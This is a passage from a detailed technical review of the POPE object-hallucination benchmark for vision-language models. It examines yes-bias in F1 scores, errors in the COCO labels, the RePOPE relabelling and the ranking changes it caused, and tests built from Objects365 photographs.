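| mPLUG-Owl | 68.06 | 66.79 | 66.82 | 7.1% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| MultiModal-GPT | 66.68 | 66.67 | 66.67 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

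InstructBLIP did best, as it had with CHAIR, but the share of absent objects it said "yes" to rose from 16% in the random set to 45% in the adversarial set. Its F1 score fell by only 11 points between the two sets because half of the questions in every set are the same positive ones, which InstructBLIP answered well.

In the adversarial set, MiniGPT-4 answered "no" to only half of the questions about absent objects, no better than random guessing. It did much better than chance on questions about objects that were present, with a recall of 83%.

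The results for these two models support the idea behind the popular and adversarial sets. Both models produced many more false positives for common objects than for random ones, and still more for objects that often appear with those in the image, especially InstructBLIP. Some of this last increase may come from missing labels, since an object that fits a scene is more likely to be present but unlabeled. The other three models add little evidence. Li and colleagues write that performance consistently falls from random to popular to adversarial, but mPLUG-Owl's F1 score rose by 0.03 points at the last step, and MultiModal-GPT's performance had almost no room to fall.

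All three sets use the same positive questions, so a model that always gives the same answer to the same input should have the same recall on each. InstructBLIP's recall was 93.93% on the first two and 93.33% on the adversarial set, a difference of nine questions. The cause may be a spelling mistake in the released data, where some of the adversarial questions ask whether there is an umbrella or an orange "in the imange", while the other sets spell the word correctly. MiniGPT-4's recall varied slightly between all three sets, so its answers probably involved some randomness. These differences are far too small to change the overall results, but they show that the second decimal place of a POPE score means very little.

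### Why a score of 66.67 is worth nothing

MultiModal-GPT said "no" once in 9,000 questions. Its F1 score of 66.67 is simply what any model gets for always saying "yes".

LLaVA's F1 score of 68.65 on the random set is only two points above the 66.67 a model would get by answering yes to every question without looking at the image. Its accuracy on that set was 54%, when guessing gives 50%. InstructBLIP's F1 score of 78.45 on the adversarial set is only about a third of the way from 66.67 to 100.

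Li and colleagues describe LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl and MultiModal-GPT as overconfident. These models answered "yes" to between 95% and 100% of the questions, so their scores mostly reflect a strong habit of saying "yes". LLaVA said "no" to only 139 of the 3,000 random questions, but 136 of those answers were right. If it had chosen when to say "no" at random, only about half would have been right. LLaVA evidently had some information about which objects were absent, but it seldom used it to answer "no".

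Li and colleagues also tested three of the models on A-OKVQA and GQA, two collections of open questions about photographs, and used ChatGPT to help match the models' answers to the correct ones. LLaVA scored 50.51 on A-OKVQA and MiniGPT-4 scored 38.69. On POPE questions about images from the same collection, LLaVA had an F1 score of 66.64, again the score of a model that always says "yes", while MiniGPT-4 had 72.47. With GQA, too, LLaVA did better on the open questions and worse on POPE. Li and colleagues conclude that hallucination and question answering are partly separate abilities, and suggest that LLaVA had an advantage on the open questions because its training included complex questions about images. The habit of saying "yes" also helps to explain the reversal, because it gives wrong answers to the half of POPE questions whose correct answer is "no" but does much less harm on open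 questions such as "What is the man holding?"

### Does the wording of the question matter?

Li and colleagues argued that POPE would be less sensitive to wording than CHAIR, because a yes-or-no question leaves less room for interpretation. To test this, they put four versions of the question to LLaVA and compared the results with CHAIR's under four versions of the caption request. The standard deviation was 0.78 points for POPE's F1 score and 3.22 points for CHAIR's object rate.

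LLaVA was a poor choice for this test because it answered "yes" to nearly every question. A model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 score of 66.67 however the question is worded, so LLaVA's stable scores don't show that POPE is robust to changes in wording.

The four scores even contain a hint that the wording did matter. When a model's recall is close to 100%, as LLaVA's was, F1 depends almost entirely on the true negative rate t:

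F1 ≈ 2 / (3 − t)

Solving for t gives a rough estimate of how many absent objects LLaVA rejected with each wording. The first figure in the table comes directly from the main results, and the other three are based on the assumption that recall stayed near 100%.

| Question | F1 | Absent objects rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a … in the image? | 68.65 | 9% |
| Can you see a … in the image? | 67.58 | about 4% |
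| Does the image contain a …? | 66.83 | about 1% |
| Have you noticed a … in the image? | 66.67 | about 0% |

LLaVA rejected about one absent object in eleven with the first wording and practically none with the last. The F1 scores differ by only two points, because raising the true negative rate from 0% to 10% adds just 2.3 points.

The comparison of standard deviations has another weakness. One is in F1 points and the other is in hallucination rates, and a one-point change doesn't mean the same thing on both scales. The caption requests also encouraged captions of different lengths, while all four POPE questions test for the same fact.

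MiniGPT-4 or InstructBLIP would have been more informative than LLaVA, because both said "no" often enough for the wording to make a visible difference. Li and colleagues used these two models when they compared POPE answers with captions, citing their more balanced answers. POPE may well be more stable than CHAIR for such models, because a one-word answer removes the effect of caption length, the main cause of CHAIR's instability. But this argument rests on the design of the test, and the trial with LLaVA adds almost no evidence for it.

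### Taking the labels from a segmentation tool

POPE needs a list of the objects in each image, and most photographs don't come with one. Li and colleagues therefore tried making the list with SEEM, a tool that automatically outlines and names the objects in a picture. They treated the objects SEEM found as present and the others as absent, then applied the same three rules. In principle, this method can build a POPE test from any collection of photographs.

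To test how well SEEM's automatic labels work, "Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models" first used them on COCO images, where the results could be compared with those from human labels. Scores were lower with SEEM in almost every case. The table shows the adversarial set.

| Model | F1, human labels | F1, SEEM | Recall, human labels | Recall, SEEM | TNR, human labels | TNR, SEEM |
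|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP | 78.45 | 71.96 | 93.3% | 96.1% | 55.4% | 28.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 71.37 | 62.70 | 83.3% | 64.0% | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| LLaVA | 66.98 | 66.38 | 99.9% | 99.2% | 1.7% | 0.3% |

On the random set, the paper reports an F1 score of 89.29 for InstructBLIP with both SEEM and human labels. The SEEM figure looks like a copying error, because the precision and recall in the same row give an F1 of 87.8. So InstructBLIP's score fell on this set too.

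Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the finer detail of SEEM's results, which made the questions harder. This is consistent with MiniGPT-4's 19-point drop in recall, since a model will miss more objects if SEEM marks small or partly hidden ones. It doesn't explain InstructBLIP's lower score, because InstructBLIP's recall rose. Its score fell because it answered "yes" to many more of the supposedly absent objects. Those answers could be hallucinations, or SEEM could have missed objects that InstructBLIP correctly identified. Li and colleagues mention the related limitation that SEEM uses its own set of labels, which may not match the human annotations.

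Neither explanation accounts for both models' results. When SEEM's labels replaced human ones, MiniGPT-4 rejected more absent objects, while InstructBLIP rejected about half as many as before. MiniGPT-4 answered "no" more often and InstructBLIP answered "yes" more often, although both were asked the same new questions. Having people check SEEM's labels would have helped to separate hard questions from mislabelled ones.

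F1, POPE's main measure, favors "yes" answers, so it also ranked two of the models in the wrong order. LLaVA, which said "yes" 99% of the time, had an F1 of 66.38 and an accuracy of 49.8%, no better than guessing. MiniGPT-4 had a lower F1, 62.70, but an accuracy of 61.9%. Li and colleagues consider the SEEM version reliable because the models mostly kept their order. The lower two did change order on this set, but that was due more to F1 than to SEEM.

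They then built SEEM-based sets from A-OKVQA and GQA images and added BLIP, an older and smaller model, to the comparison, using a version that its developers had fine-tuned to answer questions about images. BLIP beat all three VLMs on every set. On the adversarial set from A-OKVQA, its F1 score was 83.55, compared with 73.75 for InstructBLIP, even though InstructBLIP's training data had included A-OKVQA.

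BLIP's result is also an indirect check on SEEM's labels. BLIP rejected 75% of the supposedly absent objects in that set, while InstructBLIP rejected 34%. If most of InstructBLIP's false positives had been real objects that SEEM missed, BLIP would have had to miss them too. BLIP may have missed a few small or hidden objects, but it found 90% of the objects SEEM marked, so such misses can't explain most of the gap. InstructBLIP was probably hallucinating in many of these cases. BLIP answered "yes" to 57% of the questions and InstructBLIP to 82%, which suggests that training on short questions had taught BLIP to answer "no" when an object was missing. BLIP also differs from the VLMs in size and design, so the comparison can't show how much of its lead came from that training.

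## RePOPE: what changed when the labels were checked

A wrong label in POPE can cause a model's correct answer to be scored as wrong, or a wrong answer as correct. Some researchers have relabeled the objects in COCO's photographs, which shows how reliable the labels are in general. Others have checked POPE's own questions, which shows how much the errors affect its scores.

### COCO annotated a second time

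In September 2026, Penquitt and colleagues published new annotations for the 5,000 images of COCO's 2017 validation set. They hired crowd workers in India for 5,000 hours to work on this and three other datasets. The work on each image had three steps.

1. Three people looked at the image once for each of the 80 categories and put a point on every instance they found. Each could see the earlier points and added any that were missing. The instructions told them to mark doubtful objects too.
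2. Two people drew or corrected a box around each marked object.
3. At least 11 people named the object in the box or chose "can't solve". The researchers turned the votes into a probability for each category.

Experts then removed duplicate boxes, and an object entered the main count if one category had a probability above 50%.

The first step is stricter than the original procedure, which let workers skip whole groups of categories. Here three people searched every picture for a toaster, taking about two and a half seconds each on average, which comes much closer to an explicit "no" for each category.

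The number of objects rose from 36,781 to 51,487. Experts checked 600 random images for visible objects without a box and estimated that the original annotations missed 13.1% of visible objects and the new ones 6.1%.

Most of the missing objects were small. The table counts the new boxes that had practically no overlap with any original box.

| Objects included | Missing from the original annotations |
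|---|---|
| All sizes, probability at least 50% | 16,219 |
| At least 25 pixels high, probability at least 50% | 7,224 |
| At least 40 pixels high, probability at least 50% | 3,182 |
| At least 40 pixels high, probability at least 80% | 2,685 |

Five-sixths of the 16,219 objects are small or uncertain. Many of the rest lie in regions that COCO's workers had painted over as a "crowd". The number of labeled carrots rose from 371 to 2,039, apples from 239 to 1,186, and books from 1,161 to 3,218, mostly because the new annotators drew a box around every item in a pile or on a shelf.

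The figure of 16,219 is 44% of the original count, which is hard to reconcile with a miss rate of 13.1%. The experts counted fewer than eight objects per image in their sample, while the new annotations average more than ten. Perhaps the experts left out some of the smallest objects, or their sample included few of the very crowded images that contribute most to the total.

In an earlier project, *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, Singh, Yadav and colleagues found far fewer missing objects. They redrew the outlines for the same 5,000 images with a segmentation model and checked the results by hand. They also filled gaps with annotations from LVIS and about a thousand objects that detectors had found. They ended up with 40,689 objects, 3,908 more than the original, while Penquitt and colleagues ended up with 14,706 more. The number of objects COCO "missed" evidently depends on how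 small an object can be and still count.

Both projects also found mislabeled objects. In the new annotations, the number of televisions fell from 288 to 172, hot dogs from 127 to 54, and bowls from 626 to 459. Penquitt and colleagues attribute such drops mainly to ambiguous objects and inconsistent criteria. An expert who checked 200 of the original labels found six that were certainly wrong. Singh and colleagues found 410 pairs of nearly identical outlines, often of a single object with two labels. An armchair was labeled as both a chair and a couch, and a calf as both a cow and a sheep. These double labels are a minor problem for training a detector but a worse one for POPE, because one calf labeled as a sheep is enough to add "sheep" to the image's list of objects.

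### When a missing object changes a POPE answer

An object that COCO's annotators missed makes a POPE answer wrong only if no other object of its category has a label in the same image. For example, a "yes" for carrots is still correct if a bowl has three labelled carrots and twenty unlabelled ones, but a "no" is wrong if the annotators overlooked the only shred of carrot in a salad.

If COCO's workers missed each object independently with a probability of 13.1%, they would miss a category entirely 13.1% of the time when an image contains one instance of it, 1.7% when it contains two, and 0.2% when it contains three. Real misses are not independent, because a worker who overlooks one distant spectator will probably overlook the whole row. Still, POPE asks only whether a category is present, so the thousands of extra carrots and books make COCO's labels look much worse for this purpose than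 they are.

An object the annotators missed produces a wrong label only if the image's captions also omit it and POPE asks about it. Each set asks about only three of the 70 or so categories marked absent, but the popular and adversarial rules favor the objects most likely to be present and overlooked.

Similarly, a wrong label affects scoring only when the object it names is absent from the image. If annotators label a computer monitor as a television, the expected answer is still correct for a room that also has a television, but in an office without one, POPE marks a correct "no" as an error.

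Penquitt and colleagues don't report how often a category went from absent to present in an image, or the reverse, so their object counts can't be converted into an error rate for POPE. Measuring that rate required checking POPE's questions directly.

### Relabelling the questions

Lin, Niu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to correct POPE's labels, called POPE-R, in *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate*. They found a plate labelled as a bowl, a computer monitor labelled as a TV, and confusion between cars and carriages. They also removed questions that they thought even a person couldn't settle, such as whether a table holding only a bag is a dining table. They don't report how many labels they changed.

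Neuhaus and Hein published RePOPE in April 2025. Two people looked at all 500 photographs and agreed on a new label for every question: "yes" if the object is visible, "no" if it is not, and "ambiguous" if it is unclear whether the object counts. RePOPE corrects the wrong labels and drops the ambiguous questions. All three sets share the same positive questions, so the table gives them one row.

| Questions | Original label correct | Original label wrong | Ambiguous |
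|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, all sets | 76.9% | 9.3% | 13.8% |
| Negative, random | 98.4% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Negative, popular | 93.0% | 2.6% | 4.4% |
| Negative, adversarial | 90.5% | 2.2% | 7.3% |
| Negative, total | 94.0% | 1.7% | 4.3% |

Errors were more than five times as common among the positive questions as among the negative ones, even though the obvious worry about POPE is wrong "no" labels for objects that COCO's annotators missed. Of the 1,500 positive questions (first row), 1,154 kept their label, 139 changed to "no" and 207 were dropped.

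For most of the wrong positive labels, the image showed something similar or related to the listed object. The labellers found a scooter listed as a motorcycle, a mouse and keyboard as a laptop, parsley as broccoli, and a kite carried over someone's shoulder as an umbrella. The wrong negative labels mostly involved objects that are hard to see, such as people in the background or behind glass, chairs behind a tennis player, and a thin strip of carrot in coleslaw. The ambiguous cases, which COCO had treated inconsistently, included teddy bears listed as bears, motorcycles as bicycles, and airport vehicles as cars.

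If ambiguous cases are included, the error rate of the negative questions rises from 1.6% in the random set to 7.0% in the popular set and 9.5% in the adversarial set. Neuhaus and Hein report this increase, but it does not hold for plainly wrong labels alone. Those are slightly more common in the popular set than in the adversarial set, perhaps because the popular set so often asks about chairs and cars.

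An error rate of 9.3% also looks high compared with the six certain errors in 200 COCO labels. Part of the difference probably comes from how the labels are counted. People make up 30% of the objects in COCO's original annotations, and few annotators mistake something else for a person. POPE counts each category only once per photograph, which gives more weight to categories that are easily confused. The captions POPE also uses are another likely source of errors, though Neuhaus and Hein attribute the teddy bear and motorcycle errors to differing definitions among COCO's annotators.

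RePOPE found wrong or ambiguous labels on 12% of the questions in POPE's random set, 15% in the popular set and 16% in the adversarial set. *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) independently reports a similar rate. People reviewed a random sample of POPE questions for that paper and judged 16% of them invalid.

The accuracy, precision and recall that Lin, Niu and colleagues report for POPE-R, the other check, imply that 42.0% of the questions left in its random set are positive, down from 50%. The share in RePOPE's random set is 41.8%. The two teams may have disagreed about individual photographs, but both removed or reversed far more positive labels than negative ones, and by almost the same margin.

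### Two models on the random set

Neuhaus and Hein scored the same answers from 17 VLMs against both sets of labels. On the original random set, InternVL2.5-26B had the best F1 score, and the much smaller Ovis2-4B was eighth.

| Model and labels | TP | FN | FP | TN | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B, POPE | 1,402 | 98 | 60 | 1,440 | 94.7 |
| InternVL2.5-26B, RePOPE | 1,150 | 9 | 111 | 1,504 | 95.0 |
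| Ovis2-4B, POPE | 1,294 | 206 | 24 | 1,476 | 91.8 |
| Ovis2-4B, RePOPE | 1,113 | 46 | 49 | 1,566 | 95.9 |

With the original labels, InternVL's F1 is 2 × 1,402 / (2 × 1,402 + 60 + 98), or 94.7%. With the new labels, it is 2 × 1,150 / (2 × 1,150 + 111 + 9), or 95.0%. Ovis's F1, calculated the same way, rises from 91.8% to 95.9%.

Under the corrected labels, InternVL's errors fell from 158 to 120, and Ovis's fell from 230 to 95. Ovis had missed 206 objects according to the original labels, but at least 160 of these objects were either absent from the image or too ambiguous to label. InternVL had fewer such misses because it had answered "yes" for more of the disputed objects. It also gained 51 false positives, twice as many as Ovis.

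Almost all the changes on the random set affected questions whose old answer was "yes". The effect of these changes on F1 depends on how the model had answered.

| Change to the question | Model had said "yes" | Model had said "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer changes from "yes" to "no" | A true positive becomes a false positive, and F1 falls | A false negative becomes a true negative, and F1 rises |
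| Question drops out as ambiguous | A true positive disappears, and F1 falls slightly | A false negative disappears, and F1 rises |

In both rows, answering "no" helps a model's score after the relabelling and answering "yes" hurts it. Only five questions on the random set changed from "no" to "yes", too few to offset this. A model that answered "yes" less often would therefore gain more from the relabelling, unless its "no" answers were mostly on questions that kept their labels.

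Relabelling also lowered the share of questions whose correct answer is "yes", from 50% to 41.8%. InternVL answered "yes" to 48.7% of the original set, close to the correct share. On the relabelled set, it answers "yes" to 45.5% of the questions, and Ovis to 41.9%.

### The new ranking

The same pattern appears across the 17 models. The table shows results for nine of them on the random set, ordered by original yes rate.

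| Model | Yes rate, POPE | F1, POPE | F1, RePOPE | Rank, POPE | Rank, RePOPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-26B-MPO | 51.5% | 94.5 | 92.8 | 3 | 15 |
| InternVL2.5-26B | 48.7% | 94.7 | 95.0 | 1 | 4 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Llama | 48.5% | 92.6 | 92.5 | 5 | 16 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 47.6% | 94.3 | 94.9 | 4 | 6 |
| Ovis2-4B | 43.9% | 91.8 | 95.9 | 8 | 1 |
| Ovis2-8B | 43.7% | 91.7 | 95.9 | 9 | 2 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 41.9% | 90.4 | 95.5 | 12 | 3 |
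| PaliGemma2-3B | 40.2% | 88.4 | 94.2 | 15 | 10 |
| PaliGemma-3B | 39.0% | 86.9 | 92.1 | 17 | 17 |

Models that had answered "yes" to fewer than 45% of the questions gained between four and six points, while those near 50% gained little or lost points. PaliGemma-3B had the lowest yes rate and gained five points, but it stayed in last place because it still missed 141 objects that were in the images.

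A rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For these 17 models, the correlation between the rankings under the original and corrected labels is 0.28 on the random set, 0.14 on the popular set and 0.70 on the adversarial set. Many people would choose a model by its average F1 over all three sets, and for that ranking the correlation is 0.00.

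With the original labels, the 17 models' average F1 scores ranged only from 85.7 to 90.1, so a shift of two points could move a model past half of the others, and sampling error alone could reorder some models with adjacent ranks. Neuhaus and Hein also exaggerate a little when they write that InternVL2.5-8B and InternVL2.5-26B drop to the bottom. On the average of the three sets, these models fall to 12th and 10th place, and the MPO variant of InternVL2.5-26B is last.

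There is some evidence that the new ranking is better, because it is more consistent across the three sets. With the original labels, four InternVL models led the random set, but Ovis2-8B led the other two sets. With the new labels, Ovis2-4B, Ovis2-8B and InternVL2.5-78B take the top three places in every set. Some agreement is expected because the sets share most of their positive questions, but that was also true before the relabelling, when the rankings agreed less.

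### Where the new false positives came from

On the random set, the total number of false positives across the 17 models nearly doubled, from 714 to 1,316. It stayed roughly the same on the popular set and fell slightly on the adversarial set.

Neuhaus and Hein take the doubling as a sign that false positives on the original random set were an unreliable measure, and that its negative questions had become too easy. The counts support this. InternVL2.5-26B had said "yes" to 60 of the 1,500 original negative questions, or 4%. Of the 139 questions whose answer changed from "yes" to "no", it had said "yes" to somewhere between 51 and 75, or 37% to 54%. Ovis2-4B went from 1.6% to between 18% and 35%. (The counts give only a range because they don't show how each model answered the 24 negative questions that were wrong or ambiguous.)

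These 139 questions involve lookalikes, whereas most of POPE's other negative questions do so only by chance. A model may well mistake parsley for broccoli if an annotator did. By correcting the labels, Neuhaus and Hein added a small group of hard lookalike questions to each set.

It is less clear whether a "yes" to one of these questions is a hallucination. A model that accepts a scooter as a motorcycle has detected the vehicle and applied a broad name to it. It may even have learned that name from COCO during training. A model that reports a laptop where there is only a mouse and a keyboard has made a more serious mistake, but both answers count equally toward the false positive rate.

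The adversarial set shows the opposite effect, the one people usually expect from missing labels. InternVL2.5-26B had 361 false positives there, but between 95 and 119 of them concerned objects that were in the photograph or that the labellers found ambiguous, so at least a quarter of its "hallucinations" were not clear errors. *DASH* (2025) reports a higher share for PaliGemma, where 66 of 137 false positives across the three sets were correct or ambiguous.

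Label errors make up a larger share of the remaining mistakes as models improve. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system in which a VLM can answer after a single look at an image if the answer seems reliable. POPE's labels mark 234 of these quick answers as wrong. RePOPE's labels mark 137 of them as correct and exclude another 41 as ambiguous, which leaves 56 real mistakes. Label errors were bound to be common among the apparent mistakes because the system gives quick answers only when they seem reliable. Even so, someone studying the 234 errors to improve the system would have spent most of their time on COCO's labeling errors.

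### How far to trust the new labels

Two people made every decision in RePOPE, and Neuhaus and Hein don't report how often the two disagreed before settling on an answer. This hardly matters for plain errors, since people are unlikely to disagree about whether a kite is an umbrella. The line between "wrong" and "ambiguous" is much less clear, and another pair might have classed the scooter as ambiguous, like the motorized bicycle.

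The COCO re-annotation gives an idea of how much people differ on hard cases. Penquitt and colleagues had three experts rate about 200 COCO objects, half of them chosen because the crowd had doubts about the label. When the ratings were sorted into "clearly", "maybe" and "not", an individual expert's rating fell in the same category as the average of all three only 72% of the time. The researchers also found that people are more likely to accept a name when it is suggested to them, as it is when they check whether a photograph contains "a bowl". For kitchen objects, the suggested category received 90% of the probability on average when annotators saw the suggestion, and 73% when they didn't.

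Ovis2-4B takes the lead over InternVL2.5-26B only because RePOPE removed the ambiguous questions. It follows from the published counts that InternVL had said "yes" to between 182 and 201 of the 207 ambiguous positive questions, and Ovis to between 137 and 156. If RePOPE had corrected the wrong labels but kept these 207 questions with their original answer, "yes", InternVL would have an F1 of 94.8 to 95.5 on the random set, and Ovis 93.8 to 94.6. The gap would shrink from almost three points to about one, but InternVL would still be ahead.

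Removing them is still reasonable, because a benchmark shouldn't penalize a model for denying that a teddy bear is a bear. But correcting COCO's errors accounts for only half of RePOPE's effect on the order of these two models. The other half comes from these removals, which depend on the less certain judgments of two people.

The new sets also have fewer positive questions than negative ones, with 1,159 positive and 1,615 negative in the random set. F1 depends on this ratio, so RePOPE and POPE scores are not directly comparable. On the random set, a model that always answers "yes" now gets an F1 of 58.9 instead of 66.7, while one that always answers "no" gets 58% accuracy, up from 50%.

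Averaging recall and the true negative rate avoids this. By that measure, Ovis2-4B scores 96.5% on the relabelled random set and InternVL2.5-26B scores 96.2%, a gap of 0.3 points compared with 0.9 in F1. The two models are about equally good and differ mainly in the mistakes they make. InternVL misses almost no objects that are present but too often answers yes for absent ones, while Ovis's errors are split evenly between the two kinds.

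Relabelling did not make POPE much harder. Neuhaus and Hein note that many models still answer more than 90% of both the positive and the negative questions correctly, and they recommend also using a test with harder negative questions. Researchers often use a version of POPE with 27,000 questions, and RePOPE does not cover the two-thirds of them that concern images from A-OKVQA and GQA. *Mask What Matters* (2026), for example, uses RePOPE's labels for the COCO part and the original labels for the rest.

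### Why object detectors mostly kept their order

Penquitt and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion about rankings. They scored six object detectors on the original and the new COCO annotations, using only objects with a probability of at least 80% from the new set. They measured average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more of the objects, places its boxes well and gives correct detections higher confidence than wrong ones.

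| Detector | Original annotations | New annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| RT-DETR-L | 52.4 | 47.2 |
| YOLOv8-L | 51.7 | 47.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 47.1 | 43.1 |
| YOLOv8-World v2 | 44.5 | 43.8 |
| OWL-ViT | 28.7 | 28.6 |

Every score fell, mainly because the detectors missed many of the newly marked small objects. RT-DETR-L swapped ranks with YOLOv8-L, which was next to it in the order, and Faster R-CNN did the same with YOLOv8-World. The rest of the ranking stayed the same.

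One reason for the difference from POPE is that the detectors' scores were further apart. They spanned 28 points, and the new annotations lowered them by 0.1 to 5.2 points, so only detectors with close scores could swap places. On POPE's random set, the VLMs' scores spanned less than eight points, and relabelling changed them by −1.7 to +5.9 points, which was as large as the differences the benchmark was supposed to measure.

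Average precision also covers detections at every confidence level instead of using a single cutoff between "yes" and "no", so a detector that reports objects more readily gains no automatic advantage. POPE records one answer per question, and most of its label errors were incorrect "yes" labels, which raised the scores of models that readily answered "yes".

Detector rankings are not always so stable. Singh and colleagues scored fifty detectors on their own corrected version of COCO, and many pairs changed places. They compared outlines instead of boxes, and COCO's coarse original outlines had put models that draw sharp edges at a disadvantage. Most of these were query-based models, which moved up together once the outlines were more precise. As in POPE, the label errors had favored one kind of model over another.

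## Objects365: the same questions about other categories

RePOPE corrected POPE's answers but kept its questions, which cover only COCO's 80 categories and COCO's photographs. A high score could therefore reflect either good object recognition in general or particular familiarity with these categories and this kind of photograph. To find out which, Geigle, Timofte and Glavaš (2024), in *Does Object Grounding Really Reduce Hallucination of Large Vision-Language Models?*, built the same kind of questions from another dataset, Objects365.

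### Which objects POPE asks about

POPE's 9,000 questions use 86 different wordings. That number matches one wording for each of the 80 categories plus a misspelled version for the six names that begin with a vowel, so every category probably comes up at least once, but some come up far more often than others. The table counts the questions about the first 38 photographs in the released files, with 114 questions in each column.

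| Object | Positive, all sets | Negative, random | Negative, popular | Negative, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining table | 3 | 1 | 31 | 15 |
| Car | 7 | 3 | 30 | 21 |
| Chair | 1 | 1 | 30 | 4 |
| Person | 28 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Cup | 0 | 1 | 10 | 8 |
| Bottle | 3 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| All others | 72 | 107 | 1 | 52 |
| Number of different objects | 49 | 61 | 7 | 28 |

The random rule spreads its questions over 61 objects and uses none of them more than four times. The popular rule uses seven objects, and 80% of its questions are about a dining table, a car or a chair. The adversarial rule's questions are more varied, but almost a third are about a car or a dining table.

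In the popular set, the object's name is often enough to guess the answer. The answer is "no" for 30 of the 31 questions about a chair and "yes" for 28 of the 38 about a person. One procedure is to record the more common answer for each object in the first 19 photographs, then give that answer for the next 19, with "yes" for any object that hasn't come up. This procedure gets 101 of 114 popular questions right, or 89%, without using the images. InstructBLIP, the best of the five VLMs that Li and colleagues tested in 2023, got 81% on the full popular set. The same procedure gets 69% on the adversarial set.

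This imbalance doesn't mean that published POPE scores come from guessing, because a VLM normally answers each question separately and nothing in the question shows how often POPE asks about chairs. The imbalance is a problem mainly when researchers train or tune a method on POPE's questions, because the method can then raise its score just by answering "no" about chairs and tables.

### Two new sets of questions

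Objects365 has 365 categories, including all 80 of COCO's, and more labelled objects per image than COCO. Geigle and colleagues also considered Open Images, Visual Genome and LVIS, but rejected them because POPE's method requires annotations that cover every object in every image, and the annotations in those datasets are incomplete.

The researchers used Objects365 photographs to build one test from COCO's 80 categories and another from the remaining 285. Each test has random, popular and adversarial questions. The paper gives the size as 1,500 examples, but some of the published accuracies, such as 81.57%, are impossible with 1,500 questions and possible with 3,000. An "example" may therefore be a pair of one positive and one negative question.

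Geigle and colleagues trained their own VLMs instead of testing existing ones. They combined the same vision encoder with three language models, Llama-3 8B, Phi-3-mini and Vicuna 7B, and made a second version of the Vicuna model with a different connector. After aligning the connector on general image captions, they trained each model on three kinds of data:

- 400,000 short captions of COCO photographs;
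- 23,000 long descriptions, which GPT-4 had written from COCO's captions and labels;
- 170,000 yes-or-no questions from VQAv2, a set of questions about COCO photographs.

Without the yes-or-no questions, the models didn't follow POPE's instructions. All of this second-stage training data came from COCO, which is unusually narrow, so the gap in this experiment is probably larger than it would be for a model with more varied training.

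The table gives the average accuracy of the four models. Guessing would get 50%.

| Set | COCO photographs, COCO's 80 categories | Objects365 photographs, COCO's 80 categories | Objects365 photographs, other 285 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 86.8% | 81.3% | 78.3% |
| Popular | 83.4% | 72.9% | 70.7% |
| Adversarial | 79.3% | 68.8% | 61.6% |
| Average | 83.2% | 74.3% | 70.2% |

### Photographs mattered more than categories

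Average accuracy falls by almost nine points from the first column to the second, where the photographs change but the list of categories stays the same. It falls another four points from the second column to the third, where the categories change but the collection stays the same. About two-thirds of the total drop therefore came with the new photographs. Each set has 3,000 questions, so sampling error for a single accuracy is only about 1.5 points either way, too little to explain a drop of this size.

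The category effect is small for popular questions, where the main Vicuna model did slightly better on the unfamiliar categories, but it averages seven points on adversarial questions. Llama-3 and the second Vicuna model were right on only 58% of the adversarial questions about unfamiliar categories, not far above guessing. Their averages over COCO's three sets were 81% and 82%.

The drop between the first two columns may have arisen partly because the models had learned from COCO how its annotators name things. A model trained on many COCO captions may call a scooter a motorcycle. Neuhaus and Hein found that scooters are sometimes labelled as motorcycles in POPE too, so this naming raises scores on COCO but may lower them on Objects365. The Objects365 photographs may also be harder because they contain more labelled objects, some of which are probably small, and the encoder reduced every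 picture to 224 by 224 pixels.

Label errors are another possible cause. Geigle and colleagues report no manual check of the new questions, and labelling 365 categories completely is harder than labelling 80. A longer list is also more likely to contain easily confused categories. If it has separate entries for sneakers and boots, for example, the adversarial rule may produce a question about boots for a photograph of sneakers. Some of the seven-point drop could reflect doubtful labels or finer distinctions rather than unfamiliar objects. Relabelling a few hundred of the questions, as Neuhaus and Hein did for POPE, would show how much.

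Captions give some further evidence. To apply CHAIR to Objects365, Geigle and colleagues replaced its handwritten synonym list with a language model that measures how similar each caption phrase is to each category name. They set the similarity thresholds so that results on COCO resembled those of the original CHAIR. Averaged over the four models, the share of object mentions that were hallucinated rose from 3.9% on COCO to 13.9% on Objects365.

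Part of that increase comes from the longer list, which catches more invented objects. The researchers also used FaithScore, which doesn't need a category list. It splits a caption into separate statements and has a second model check each one against the image. By this measure, the share of false statements rose only from 8.8% to 12.0%. FaithScore also covers colors, counts and relations, so the two increases aren't directly comparable, but both suggest that the models described unfamiliar photographs less accurately.

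### Does learning to locate objects help?

Geigle and colleagues built these tests to check a claim from earlier papers that training a model to locate objects makes it hallucinate less. The claim is plausible because a model has to find a chair to draw a correct box around it, but most of the evidence came from yes-or-no questions about COCO images.

The researchers tried two kinds of training. In referring-expression training, the model reads a description of something in the picture and gives the coordinates of a box around it, or reads the coordinates and writes the description. In grounded-caption training, the model writes a caption and adds a box for each object it mentions. Each of the four VLMs had a base version with neither kind of training, a version with each kind alone, and a version with both.

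The models did learn to locate objects. After training on referring expressions, three of the four placed the box correctly in 62% to 67% of cases on RefCOCO, a standard test. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two covered together. Adding grounded captions raised the results to between 71% and 74%. The fourth, the second Vicuna model, did much worse, improving from 31% to 42%.

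Accuracy on the POPE-style questions did not improve consistently. The table shows the average change, in percentage points, after training on referring expressions alone.

| Questions | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO photographs, COCO's categories | −1.9 | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| Objects365 photographs, COCO's categories | −3.5 | +1.8 | +3.8 |
| Objects365 photographs, other categories | −5.6 | −0.9 | +3.8 |

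All four models got worse on the random questions in all three tests and better on the adversarial ones, a pattern that isn't visible in the averages. Geigle and colleagues rightly conclude that the training doesn't reliably help, but it clearly affected the models' answers.

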